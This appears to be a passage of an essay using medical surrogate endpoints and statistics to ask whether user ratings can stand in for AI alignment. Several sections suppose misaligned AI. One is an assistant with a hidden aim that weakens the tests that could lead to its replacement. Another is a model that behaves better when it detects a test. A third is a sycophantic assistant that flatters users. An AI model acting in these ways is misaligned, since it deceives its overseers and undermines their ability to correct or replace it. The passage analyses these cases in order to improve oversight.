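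Much now depends on that record. In July 2026, enlicitide became the first approved pill that lowers LDL by blocking the protein PCSK9. Two trials with 3,207 participants had shown that it cut LDL by 56% and 59%, but no trial had yet shown its effect on heart attacks. Ray expects a benefit in proportion to the fall in LDL, because injected antibodies against PCSK9 have already produced one. This seems likely, but it depends on the drug having no serious effect besides lowering LDL.

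Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 22 mg/dL compared with placebo, which at the statin rate should have cut cardiovascular events by about 13%. It also raised systolic pressure by 4.5 points, which, going by the pooled blood pressure trials, should have increased events by about 11%. Multiplying the two effects gives roughly 4% fewer events, whereas the trial recorded 25% more. The arithmetic is crude, since the blood pressure trials lowered pressure and torcetrapib raised it. But the lower end of the confidence interval was still a 9% increase, so the prediction from two of medicine's best surrogates together appears to have been in the wrong direction.

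HIV trials have used two surrogates, the CD4 count (the number of immune cells of a type that the virus destroys) and viral load (the amount of virus in the blood). Early trials relied on the CD4 count. *Introduction to Clinical Trials* (May and Gillen, 2018) describes the Concorde trial, in which 877 people without symptoms took the drug zidovudine immediately and 872 took a placebo until they became ill. Within three months, the CD4 count was 30 cells higher in the immediate group, a highly significant difference. After about three years, 175 people in that group and 171 in the other had developed AIDS or died. There were 95 deaths with immediate treatment and 76 with deferred treatment, a difference that could be due to chance.

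Viral load worked better as a surrogate once combinations of drugs could suppress the virus for long periods. Hammer and colleagues reported in 1997 that adding indinavir to two older drugs lowered viral load much further, and that 6% of patients on the three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% on the older two. In 2000, the HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group pooled 16 trials of older drugs and found that each tenfold fall in a patient's viral load was associated with about half the risk of AIDS or death. The group still called both viral load and CD4 count imperfect surrogates, because two comparisons of treatments could show similar effects on the markers but different effects on the disease. Viral load also doesn't measure a drug's toxic effects.

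### What the better surrogates had in common

Dozens of trials of treatments that lower blood pressure or LDL had counted strokes, heart attacks and deaths. The number of drug classes matters as much as the number of trials. A single class might owe its benefit to some other effect and just happen to change the surrogate too. If drugs with different mechanisms and side effects all help in proportion to how much they change one measure, that change is by far the most likely explanation. HDL had little support of this kind when Pfizer began its trial. The case for it rested heavily on the observation that people with high HDL had less heart disease.

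The evidence for HIV viral load as a surrogate is narrower, but the virus causes the disease and the drugs work by suppressing it. The CD4 count measures a later step, the loss of immune cells that the virus causes. In 2009, two trials with about 5,800 participants in total found that interleukin-2, which raises the CD4 count without attacking the virus, did not reduce serious illness or death.

Even strong evidence that something causes a disease may not make it a good surrogate, though. Genetic studies had long pointed to lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), another particle that carries cholesterol, as a cause of heart disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) describes a seven-year trial of pelacarsen, a drug that lowers Lp(a), in more than 8,300 patients. Pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by 78% but had no effect on the time to a heart attack, stroke, urgent artery procedure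 or cardiovascular death. Ray told Campbell that he still considers Lp(a) a cause. He wonders whether treatment came too late, or whether it helps only patients with higher levels or other risks that are poorly controlled. He may be right, but doctors who treat patients like those in the trial cannot take a fall in Lp(a) as a sign of benefit.

### How common failure is

We can't answer this from individual cases, because people choose them to make a point. Surveys are more useful, and the ones for cancer are discouraging. In a 2015 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Prasad and colleagues collected studies that had compared effects on a surrogate with effects on survival across many cancer trials. They classed 34 of the 65 correlations (52%) as low (0.7 or less), 16 (25%) as medium, and 15 (23%) as high (0.85 or more). With a correlation of 0.7, differences in the effect on the surrogate account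 for about half of the variation in the effect on survival. For progression-free survival in the checkpoint inhibitor trials, DeMets and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.42 (0.04 to 0.81), which means the surrogate accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

For chronic diseases other than cancer, the main problem is missing evidence. Wallach and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2024) examined 37 surrogates that the FDA lists as a possible basis for approval and that trials had used as their main endpoint. For 22 (59%), they found no published meta-analysis pooling trials to relate the surrogate to an outcome. Most of the meta-analyses that did exist did not provide strong evidence of a link.

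These figures are not failure rates. A surrogate without a meta-analysis may still be good. A low correlation can mean that the surrogate is useless, but it can also arise because small trials measure survival imprecisely, or because patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses. A drug that improves a weak surrogate may still prolong life. The surveys show that doctors often cannot predict how much a patient will gain, but they do not show that drugs approved on surrogates commonly kill patients.

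The count also depends on how a surrogate is defined. In *A framework for the definition and interpretation*, Ciani, Manyara and colleagues found no consensus on whether intermediate results that patients can feel, such as fewer attacks of angina, are surrogates or outcomes in their own right. A similar question arises with BELLINI, where symptoms took a median of 12.5 months to worsen with venetoclax and 4.3 months with placebo, according to Cortese. Someone who values that delay might not call the trial a failure of the surrogate, at least for patients who escaped the early infections.

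Famous cases give a distorted picture of surrogates, mainly because surprising results are more memorable. Another trial in which a blood pressure drug prevents strokes rarely becomes a teaching example. May and Gillen's course illustrates the problem with surrogates through Concorde, CAST and the interferon trial, all of them failures. This is sensible, since students need to see what can go wrong, but a student who took the three as a representative sample would badly overestimate how often surrogates fail.

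Other failures remain undiscovered. Researchers learn that a surrogate has misled them only if someone runs a trial long and large enough to measure the outcome. Without CAST, encainide and flecainide might have stayed in use for years. The kind of mistake that the interferon investigators avoided is even harder to find, because companies usually abandon a drug that does not move the expected marker. The well-known cases overstate the failure rate among surrogates that researchers have checked, and they are little help in estimating the rate among the rest.

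The record on user ratings has a similar gap. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update became famous because people noticed the change within days. An update that raised ratings and slowly made users worse off, or better off, could easily have gone unrecorded. A fair estimate would require listing the updates before knowing how any of them turned out.

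## How a measure can improve while the outcome gets worse

Nobody has a fair count of how often good ratings mislead. But statisticians understand fairly well how a surrogate can fail, and a developer can check a planned update against that knowledge. In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four causal structures in which a treatment's effect on a surrogate misrepresents its effect on the outcome. Fleming later reviewed them in a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

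### Four causal structures

In the simplest case, the surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV who have a low CD4 count are more likely to infect their babies, but raising the count with interleukin-2 does not reduce transmission, because the low count does not cause transmission. Similarly, users of an AI coding assistant might tend to leave a thumbs up when their program works. If an update made the assistant ask for a thumbs up at the end of each task, it would get more of them, but the programs would be no better.

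A treatment can also improve a surrogate by acting on only one of several paths to the outcome. Some patients carry gut bacteria that resist the antibiotic vancomycin and can cause dangerous bloodstream infections. A trial that counted those infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers wanted instead to measure whether a drug cleared the bacteria from the gut. But a drug could do that and leave the same bacteria on the skin, where they could still cause infections. Similarly, an update to an AI model could remove the errors that users see when they run the programs it writes, but not the security flaws. Users would benefit, but less than their ratings suggest.

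If a treatment helps patients without affecting the surrogate, the surrogate won't show the benefit, as happened with interferon gamma. Fleming recalled that the researchers first planned to use bacterial killing as their endpoint, to spare half of the children three placebo injections a week, but came to worry that this marker might mislead them. Similarly, an update that fixed the security flaws would hardly change the ratings.

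Finally, a treatment can affect the outcome independently of its effect on the measure, as encainide and flecainide did in CAST. For example, an update could make the assistant write whole programs where it used to explain the steps. Users would be pleased and the programs would work well, but students using it would stop learning to program.

Separate effects are the most dangerous because they can make the outcome worse even as the measure improves. Each of the other three cases, taken alone, leaves the outcome unchanged or improves it. Separate effects also vary between treatments. In the Institute of Medicine talk, Fleming described three attempts to lower hemoglobin A1c, a marker of blood sugar, that caused different harms. Troglitazone damaged the liver, rosiglitazone and a related drug appeared to increase heart attacks and strokes, and an aggressive strategy of lowering blood sugar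 to normal raised the death rate.

Even when a surrogate correctly predicts the outcome in one trial, the drug may also affect the outcome in ways the surrogate doesn't measure. A diabetes drug might prevent 20% of cardiovascular events, exactly as its effect on hemoglobin A1c predicts, but only because an extra benefit and an extra harm cancel out. Another drug with the same effect on hemoglobin A1c and the same harm, but without the extra benefit, would prevent fewer events than predicted.

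### Why a perfect correlation is not enough

A surrogate can correlate perfectly with the outcome within each group of a trial and still mislead about the treatment's effect. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) describes a hypothetical randomized trial in which the surrogate predicts the outcome exactly within each group, so that all the patients in a group lie on one straight line on a plot of outcome against surrogate. The treated and control groups can still have different lines, and then the group with the better average surrogate value can have the worse average outcome.

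User ratings could rise while the benefit to users falls. Suppose users give a model one to five stars, and each star given to the old version corresponds to exactly 2 units of real benefit. The new version has a friendlier tone that inflates every rating by a third, so each star corresponds to only 1.5 units. The average rating rises from 4.0 to 4.5, but the average benefit falls from 8.0 to 6.75. A researcher who studied either version alone would find a perfect correlation between ratings and benefit.

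Baker and Kramer's own example concerns adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Two trials in 2003 had found that aspirin reduces adenomas. Baker and Kramer argued that this did not show that aspirin prevents bowel cancer, even if every bowel cancer starts as an adenoma, because only some adenomas can become cancer. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 untreated people have adenomas, that 40 of them have dangerous ones, and that half of the people with dangerous ones get cancer. If a drug cut the number of people with adenomas, the surrogate, to 300 but raised the number with dangerous ones to 60, cancers would rise from 20 to 30.

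Baker and Kramer pointed to a real trial with a similar pattern. Men on finasteride had fewer prostate cancers than men on placebo, but more of the aggressive type. This suggested that finasteride might increase deaths from prostate cancer, but longer follow-up did not show this. Goodman and colleagues reported in 2019 that 42 men in the finasteride group and 56 in the placebo group had died of the disease. Baker and Kramer had shown that a treatment could improve a surrogate while making the outcome worse, but death counts were needed to find out whether finasteride had done so.

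A trial in patients with kidney failure came closer to a true reversal. It compared a standard and a high dose of epoetin, a drug that raises hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. Within the trial, each 10-point increase in hematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so Fleming estimated that it should have cut the death rate by at least 25%. Instead, the death rate was 30% higher in the high-dose group. Besarab and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.9 for the relative risk of death or a heart attack, which is compatible with no effect but not with the predicted benefit.

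Baker and Kramer named two situations in which a perfect correlate would give the right answer. In the first, both groups share the same line, so a given surrogate value predicts the same outcome with or without treatment. This is the main condition Prentice set in 1989. In the second, researchers can predict both lines accurately from earlier studies. Baker and Kramer thought this was rarely possible, because earlier studies usually tested somewhat different treatments and each produced a different line.

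### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the worst of these failures the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal definitions of validity that statisticians had proposed. Later authors often use the term more loosely, requiring only that the surrogate be correlated with a better outcome, whether or not it causes it.

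In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways a treatment could improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of eye measurements as markers of brain disease, summarizes them. The treatment may have a direct harmful effect on the outcome. Confounding may explain the association between the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may affect the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome.

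A direct effect is the same as the separate effects that Fleming and DeMets described. Confounding means that another factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Among patients with kidney failure, for example, the sickest may have low hematocrit and also die sooner. High hematocrit would then be associated with survival even if raising it artificially did harm. With an AI assistant, people with easier problems might both give higher ratings and benefit more. An update that made the assistant sound too certain might please users and lead some of them to act on wrong answers, yet the overall association between ratings and benefit could still be positive.

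The remaining route is a failure of transitivity. If a treatment raises the surrogate, and the surrogate improves the outcome, it seems to follow that the treatment improves the outcome. For averages across a population, it does not. In this invented example, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, S, and there is no confounding:

| Share of people | Treatment's effect on S | Effect of one unit of S on the outcome | Treatment's effect on the outcome |
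|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 40% | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.6 | −1.8 |

The treatment raises S on average, and S improves the outcome on average, but the treatment makes every person worse off. Multiplying the two averages gives +0.12, which is the wrong average effect on the outcome because the people whose S goes up are the ones S harms. The average effect on the outcome equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of the two effects, which measures how they vary together from person to person. Here the covariance is −1.92, so the average effect is 0.12 − 1.92 = −1.8.

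S could be satisfaction with an AI assistant, which matters because people are more likely to act on advice they like. Suppose an update makes the assistant more flattering. Most users ask it about their personal quarrels. They enjoy the flattery, and the more satisfied they are, the more readily they follow one-sided advice. The rest use it to study, and satisfaction keeps them working, but the flattery irritates them and they give up sooner. The company would see only that average satisfaction had risen, unless it knew which group each user belonged to and compared the two.

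These figures are extreme, since higher satisfaction harms most of the users, but the paradox can occur even when satisfaction helps everyone. If each unit of satisfaction were worth +0.1 to the 60% and +3 to the 40%, the update would still change the outcome by −1.14 on average, because the majority would gain very little and the minority would lose a lot. The paradox cannot arise this way if the update lowers nobody's satisfaction and satisfaction harms nobody.

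The review of retinal markers says one can have more confidence in the surrogate if the answer to all three questions is "probably not", but calls this assessment subjective. "Probably not" seems a fair answer to each question for an update that only corrects arithmetic mistakes. That answer would be much harder to defend for an update that changes the assistant's manner, because tone can both please people and influence their decisions.

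### Estimating the risk in a new study

Statisticians have tried to replace some of this judgment with calculation. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions, for measures on which higher values are better, that together rule out the paradox:

- People with higher surrogate values have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, so that at least as many treated as untreated people are above any given level.
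- Among people with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

The conditions require more than a better average. In the transitivity example, if everyone starts with the same value of S, the distribution of S does not shift upward, because 40% of people end up with a lower value than before. The inflated-stars example fails the condition that compares people with equal ratings, because a user who gives four stars gained 8 units from the old version but only 6 from the new one.

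Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out two difficulties with these conditions. First, they are sufficient to rule out the paradox but not necessary, so a surrogate can violate them without the paradox occurring. Second, researchers can check them only in a study that measured the outcome, where they can see directly whether the treatment did harm. But researchers want to know whether the paradox will occur in a new study that measures only the surrogate.

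Hsiao and colleagues start with an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. From it they estimate two curves, one for the treated group and one for the control group, that give the average outcome at each value of the surrogate. These curves may be different in the new study, so they generate hundreds of random variations on them. For each pair of curves, they calculate what the treatment's effect on the outcome would be, given the surrogate values recorded in the new study. The share of pairs that imply harm is the "resilience probability", a confusing name because a high value means that the paradox is likely.

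They tried this on two HIV trials that compared three-drug with two-drug treatment. The earlier one, an indinavir trial reported by Hammer and colleagues in 1997, provided CD4 counts and viral loads for 830 patients. From the later one they used only the CD4 counts of 352 patients. The resilience probability was 0.014, with a standard error about as large. They also calculated a resilience bound, the level that 90% of the simulated effects exceeded, and it was above zero, which suggests a low risk. But the outcome here was viral load, which is itself a surrogate, so the result doesn't measure the risk that the drugs would shorten patients' lives.

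The answer also depends on how far the curves can deviate from the originals. Hsiao and colleagues had to choose this limit themselves, since a single earlier study gives no information about how much such curves vary between studies. They therefore also report a resilience set, the range of choices for which the bound stays at or above zero. The bound became negative when they allowed much larger deviations than in the main analysis.

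Another limitation is that the random curves are centered on the old ones, so they are as likely to be too favorable to the treatment as too unfavorable. That may be reasonable when the new treatment resembles the old one. But a drug with a new toxic effect would lower the treated group's curve, and the earlier study would not show by how much. The same is true of an AI update that changes the assistant in a way no earlier update did. A company that has only collected ratings also lacks the earlier study that the method requires.

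Researchers can estimate how much the curves vary if they have several earlier studies. To do this, Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, assume that the curves in all the studies, old and new, are random variations on a common pair. They call this "a rather strong assumption". The estimated probability of the paradox can also depend heavily on the choice of model. In one simulation setting, the true probability was 0.078, and the average estimate was 0.082 with flexible curves but 0.838 with straight lines.

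Hsiao and Parast also applied the method to a schizophrenia trial that compared risperidone with an older drug, haloperidol. They treated 28 of the participating psychiatrists as separate studies. The surrogate was the change on an 18-item symptom scale, and the outcome was the change on a 30-item one. They set aside two psychiatrists. Among the first psychiatrist's patients, risperidone had looked better on the short scale but worse on the long one. Among the second's, it had looked better on both. The estimated probability of the paradox was 0.15 for the first psychiatrist and 0.02 for the second. Hsiao and Parast take this as a sign that the method can tell such cases apart, but the evidence is weak because the standard errors, 0.345 and 0.308, were far larger than the difference between the estimates.

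Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so even a perfect trial does not reveal how individual effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are related. The transitivity example illustrates the same problem. Many methods rely on an assumption about this relationship that no data can test. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead consider a range of possibilities that fit the data and plan for the worst one.

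The measure is the reduction in error when effects on the surrogate are used to predict individual effects on the outcome. If Δ*Y* is the treatment's effect on one person's outcome and Δ*g* is its effect on a suitably transformed surrogate, the reduction is the average of (Δ*Y*)² minus the average of (Δ*Y* − Δ*g*)². It is zero if the surrogate is ignored and negative if using the surrogate makes the predictions worse. The method picks the transformation with the largest worst-case reduction. If the data don't rule out that the surrogate predicts effects in the wrong direction, the method shrinks the transformation toward zero, which amounts to advice not to use the surrogate. Because of this caution, the method also makes less use of good surrogates.

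The measure can be positive even when the treatment does not help on average. Suppose everyone in the transitivity example starts with the same surrogate and outcome values. With a straight-line transformation, the measure is positive, at about 9% of its maximum, although the treatment harms everyone. A curved transformation, which the method also permits, would reveal the harm.

Liu and colleagues also extend the method to new populations, assuming that people there would respond to the treatment as people with the same baseline characteristics did in the original trial. This could help an AI company judge whether findings about an update in one country apply to users in another. It would not help with the next update, because that is a different treatment.

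## What user ratings would have to stand in for

Every test of a surrogate, including Prentice's, compares it with a measured outcome. The CAST investigators could count deaths, and nobody disputed that deaths mattered. An AI company that wants to test user ratings against alignment has no comparable measure. People may agree on a general definition of alignment but still look for different things when they check a model for it.

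### Five possible outcomes

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant whether she can stop paying rent until her landlord repairs the heating. The assistant says yes and drafts a letter to the landlord. She is relieved and gives the answer a thumbs up. But where she lives, tenants may withhold rent only if they pay it into a special account, and two months later the landlord starts eviction proceedings.

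One way to judge the assistant is by what the tenant thinks of it later. A company could ask users for a second rating after a few weeks, once they have acted on the advice. The first rating should match the second fairly well when people quickly find out whether an answer worked, as with a recipe or a fix for a crashing program. The tenant needed two months to find out, and some people never do. A man who ends a friendship on an assistant's advice can't see how the friendship would have gone, and may always believe the advice was good.

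Researchers could instead check whether users come away with accurate beliefs by quizzing them before and after a conversation on questions that experts can answer. Ratings can reflect accuracy only as far as users recognize mistakes, and people often ask about things they don't know. The tenant asked her question because she didn't know the answer, so she couldn't spot the error. Users may even rate a mistake higher than the truth if it confirms what they hoped to hear.

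The user's welfare is a broader outcome that includes health, money, relationships and skills. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant and compare their debts, exam results or answers to a well-being questionnaire six months later. One update probably has a small effect on most people's lives, so the trial would have to be large. Detecting a difference of one-fiftieth of a standard deviation in well-being would take about 39,000 people in each group. That would be an enormous medical trial but a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, so finding enough users would be easier than persuading them to answer the questionnaire. Ratings measure a little of welfare directly, because being pleased is part of it, but they miss harm that comes late or that people don't trace back to the assistant.

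Developers also care whether a model follows instructions and their own stated principles. Trained reviewers can check this by comparing a sample of conversations with the written rules. One rule might require an assistant to ask where a tenant lives before it answers a legal question. Ratings probably show fairly well whether the assistant did what the user asked, but they are a poor guide to whether it followed rules that limit what users can get. If an assistant refuses to help forge a prescription, the user may give it a thumbs down for following the rules.

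Finally, assistants do things that no user rates. The landlord who receives the letter can't rate it. Some assistants also work for hours on a company's software without anyone reading each step. Developers can examine records of such work or stage tests, but a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Ratings would be evidence about this conduct only if models that treat users well also tend to behave well elsewhere.

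An update can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. For instance, if it made the assistant quicker to contradict people, users might end up with more accurate beliefs but stop asking for help they need. The claim that ratings track alignment is therefore several claims, and some may be true while others are false.

### When a report is itself the outcome

A trial of a painkiller can use patients' pain scores as its main result without showing that the scores predict anything else, because how a patient feels is itself an outcome. Patients also report on the care they receive. In the talk *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (2015), the health researcher Ron Hays argues that patients are the best source of information on how well staff communicated and how easy it was to get care.

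A rating can measure a user's experience in the same way. If a company wants to know whether people liked an answer, a thumbs up is direct evidence, though only from the few who leave one, whereas a pain trial asks every patient at set times. But if the company takes the thumbs up as a sign that the answer was true or did the user good, it is using the rating as a surrogate.

The objection that user ratings are not surrogates holds only if alignment means giving users answers they like. A model could be aligned by that definition and still mislead people who enjoy talking to it.

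### Patient satisfaction and survival

The closest medical parallel to user ratings is patient satisfaction, which many people take as a sign of good care. According to Hays, patient surveys made up 30% of US hospitals' scores in a federal pay-for-performance program in 2014.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) examined whether satisfied patients live longer. In a national survey, 36,428 American adults answered five questions about their care, such as whether their doctors listened carefully and spent enough time with them. Over an average of 3.9 years, 1,396 of them died. After adjustment for age, income, health and earlier use of care, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher death rate than the least satisfied quarter (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). The two middle quarters hardly differed from the least satisfied.

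The most satisfied patients also spent 9% more on prescription drugs in the following year. Fenton and colleagues suggested that some doctors keep patients happy by agreeing to tests and treatments that do little good and carry risks. A sycophantic assistant that endorses a user's bad plan would make a similar mistake. Alternatively, very sick patients may rely on their doctors more and so appreciate them more. But when the researchers excluded the sickest patients, the hazard ratio rose to 1.44 (1.10 to 1.88).

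*Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the same data, separating deaths that good care might have prevented from deaths that it could not have. It found a statistically significant association only for the non-preventable deaths. Hays, who worked on the reanalysis, gives a hazard ratio of 1.26 (p = 0.03) for those deaths and 1.23 (p = 0.32) for the preventable ones. The two estimates are nearly equal, and the second was not significant largely because only 21% of the 1,287 deaths were preventable.

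If satisfied patients were dying because of their care, we would expect satisfaction to be more strongly associated with the deaths that depend most on care. The association was equally strong for other deaths, which suggests that the satisfied patients were different to begin with, perhaps sicker in ways the survey missed. This is not conclusive, because needless treatment can also kill people whom good treatment could not have saved.

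Xu and colleagues also found that more than half of the respondents were in a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking a year later, so a single survey is a poor measure of satisfaction over several years. Among people who stayed in the same quarter, the most satisfied died at about the same rate as the least satisfied (hazard ratio 1.09, p = 0.54). Of the five survey questions, only the one about whether the doctor spent enough time with the patient was significantly associated with mortality. That would make sense if doctors spend longer with patients who are seriously ill.

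Several members of the original team repeated the study with more people. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) used data on 92,952 adults, 907 of whom died during their two years in the survey. After adjustment only for social factors such as age and income, satisfaction had no clear association with mortality (odds ratio 0.91, 0.73 to 1.14). Because deaths were rare, the odds ratio is close to a relative risk. After further adjustment for health, higher satisfaction was associated with higher odds of death (odds ratio 1.57, 1.25 to 1.98). This association appeared only in women, which nobody had predicted.

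Jerant and colleagues argue that hidden illness is an unlikely explanation, because adjusting for health should then have weakened the association, but instead brought it out. However, the health measures came largely from the patients themselves, and cheerful people may rate both their doctors and their own health highly. A satisfied woman who calls her health good may then be sicker than a dissatisfied woman who gives the same answer. Comparing the two would make satisfaction look dangerous, but the survey can't show whether this happened.

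Other studies point the other way. *Mortality among patients with acute myocardial infarction* reports slightly better outcomes among heart attack patients who felt that their care had been patient-centered, even after adjustment for the treatment they received. In *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, Doyle, Graves and Gruber (2019) compared similar patients from the same postal code who ended up in different hospitals. The comparison resembles a randomized trial because chance largely determines which ambulance company picks up a patient in an emergency, and the companies favor different hospitals.

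The study covered 546,700 emergencies among patients on Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for people over 65. Hospitals with lower satisfaction scores had more deaths and readmissions. The Upshot's *Finding the signal in the noise of hospital quality metrics* (2017), which describes an earlier version of the paper, reports that a satisfaction score 10 points higher was associated with a mortality rate 2.8 percentage points lower. An ordinary regression, which did not use the ambulances to correct for differences between patients, gave a gap of only 0.6 percentage points in deaths within a year.

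This design is stronger than a survey of satisfied and dissatisfied people, but it addresses a different question. It suggests that satisfied patients are a sign of a good hospital, which may also have more nurses and better surgeons. A bad hospital would therefore not necessarily save lives by pleasing its patients in some other way.

Studies of safety are mixed but lean toward a positive link with patient ratings. *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,390 US hospitals. Those with the top safety grade averaged 3.3 out of 5 on patients' overall rating, and those with a D averaged 2.2. Hospital averages cannot show whether the satisfied patients were the ones who received safe care. A 2013 review of 55 studies, *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, found mostly positive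 links with safety and effectiveness.

The latest review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), is less favorable. Of the 30 relevant studies it found, seven showed a consistent positive link, six showed none and 17 had mixed results. No study found that patients were happier where care was less safe. The reviewers, who work for a charity that provides patient surveys, rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. A question about overall satisfaction is more like a thumbs up than a question about a specific part of care is. All six studies that found no link asked only about overall satisfaction, but so did five of the seven that found a consistent link.

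Hospitals with more satisfied patients are probably somewhat better on average, and the evidence does not show that satisfying patients causes their deaths. But it also does not justify concluding that care was good because one patient was satisfied, or that care has improved because satisfaction has risen. Similarly, the higher-rated of two AI assistants may usually be the better one, even if some updates raise ratings by making an assistant worse.

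*Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* attributes much of the uncertainty to researchers being ethically unable to assign patients to be satisfied or dissatisfied. But AI companies' A/B tests already assign people at random to versions that please them to different degrees, so a company could learn a great deal by measuring something besides ratings in the same tests.

### Two assistants with the same ratings

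Two AI assistants could give equally good answers in every conversation that a user might rate, even if one of them also had an aim of its own. When working unattended on its developer's software, where users never see what it does, that assistant would weaken the tests that might lead the developer to replace it.

Any set of ratings is then equally likely with either assistant. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a developer has the harmful assistant, after seeing the ratings, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of these two likelihoods, which is 1. A developer who starts with a 1% probability of having the harmful assistant should still assign it 1% after a million ratings.

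Reviews of a much smaller number of tasks would help. Suppose that the harmful assistant weakens a test in one out of every 100 unattended tasks, that the other assistant never does, and that reviewers always notice. The harmful assistant would get through 300 reviewed tasks without weakening a test only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). If the reviewers find nothing in 300 tasks, the developer's estimate of the chance that the assistant is harmful should fall from 1% to about 0.05%. This assumes that the assistant can't tell which tasks people will review.

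The example does not show that any real model has hidden aims, and it assumes no link between rated and unrated behavior. In practice there may be a link, because the same training shapes both. A model that deceives its developer might also be a little less honest with users, and some of them might notice. Ratings would then carry some information about unrated behavior. To find out how much, researchers would have to observe unrated behavior in many models; collecting more ratings would not help. The link could also fail in the worst cases, because a model that had a hidden aim and understood how its developer judged it would have a good reason to please users.

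### Testing one outcome at a time

Researchers can test whether ratings predict a specific outcome even if people disagree about what alignment is. Medical researchers validate surrogates for particular outcomes, not for health in general. They have shown that lowering blood pressure predicts fewer strokes without having to decide how bad a stroke is compared with heart failure, which doxazosin made more common. AI researchers could likewise test whether updates that raise ratings also make users' beliefs more accurate, since people who disagree about alignment can still agree on whether, for example, a tenant has understood the law.

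Such a test would support a limited claim, for example that ratings predict accuracy for cooking questions but not for legal ones. The company could then rely on ratings for cooking questions and check answers to legal questions another way. A few studies have already measured both how much people approve of an AI model and how it affects them.

Combining the outcomes into one score too early can hide harm. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance*, a brief on an October 2025 meeting of trial experts, criticizes the usual practice in heart trials of counting deaths, strokes and heart attacks as equal events. If an AI company counted errors in the same way, it would record 50 fewer errors after an update that removed 100 wrong dates and added 50 dangerous errors about drug doses. The brief describes an alternative, the Desirability of Outcome Ranking, in which patients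 and others with a stake in the results help rank the outcomes from best to worst. Researchers then compare where the patients in each group fall in that ranking.

A ranking still requires a judgment about what matters more, and users and developers may disagree. They need to resolve that disagreement only when an update improves one outcome and worsens another. If an update leaves more users with false beliefs about drug doses and improves nothing except ratings, the company can reject it without fully defining alignment.

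A more serious limitation of testing the outcomes separately is that good results on some do not show that the others are good. The harmful assistant in the thought experiment would pass every test of users' beliefs and welfare as easily as the harmless one if its work on the developer's software did not affect those users. A developer can find that kind of harm only by examining the unattended work.

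## The Prentice criteria applied to user ratings

An AI company can test user ratings against a chosen outcome, such as whether an answer served the user, if it can measure that outcome for at least some answers. To test a surrogate, most statisticians start from a definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989).

### The definition and the four conditions

Trials usually test the hypothesis that two treatments do not differ. Prentice called a measure a surrogate for an outcome if testing this hypothesis on the measure is also a valid way of testing it on the outcome. A treatment must therefore change the outcome if and only if it changes the surrogate. Prentice did not require the surrogate to show how large the effect is, because researchers would have found a quantitative requirement much harder to apply.

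Under this definition, whether a measure is a surrogate depends on the treatment being tested. Prentice suggested that smoking records might stand in for lung cancer in a comparison of anti-smoking education programs, but not in a trial of a pill to prevent lung cancer, because the pill would not work by changing how much people smoke.

In the formulas below, Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, and f(Y | Z) is the distribution of the outcome among people who received a given treatment. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, list Prentice's criteria as four conditions:

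1. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment affects the outcome: f(Y | Z) ≠ f(Y).
3. The surrogate is informative about the outcome: f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y).
4. Among people with the same surrogate value, the outcome does not depend on the treatment: f(Y | S, Z) = f(Y | S).

The fourth condition does most of the work. The overall outcome under a treatment is an average over the possible surrogate values, weighted by how often each occurs:

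f(Y | Z) = Σ f(Y | S, Z) × f(S | Z)

A treatment can therefore change the outcome by changing how often each surrogate value occurs, or by changing what happens to people who have a given value. The fourth condition rules out the second, so the treatment can affect the outcome only by changing the surrogate. Without this condition, researchers who look only at the surrogate could miss any amount of harm or benefit.

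Encainide and flecainide met the other three conditions. If the risk of death had depended only on the number of extra beats, as the fourth condition requires, the drugs would have saved lives.

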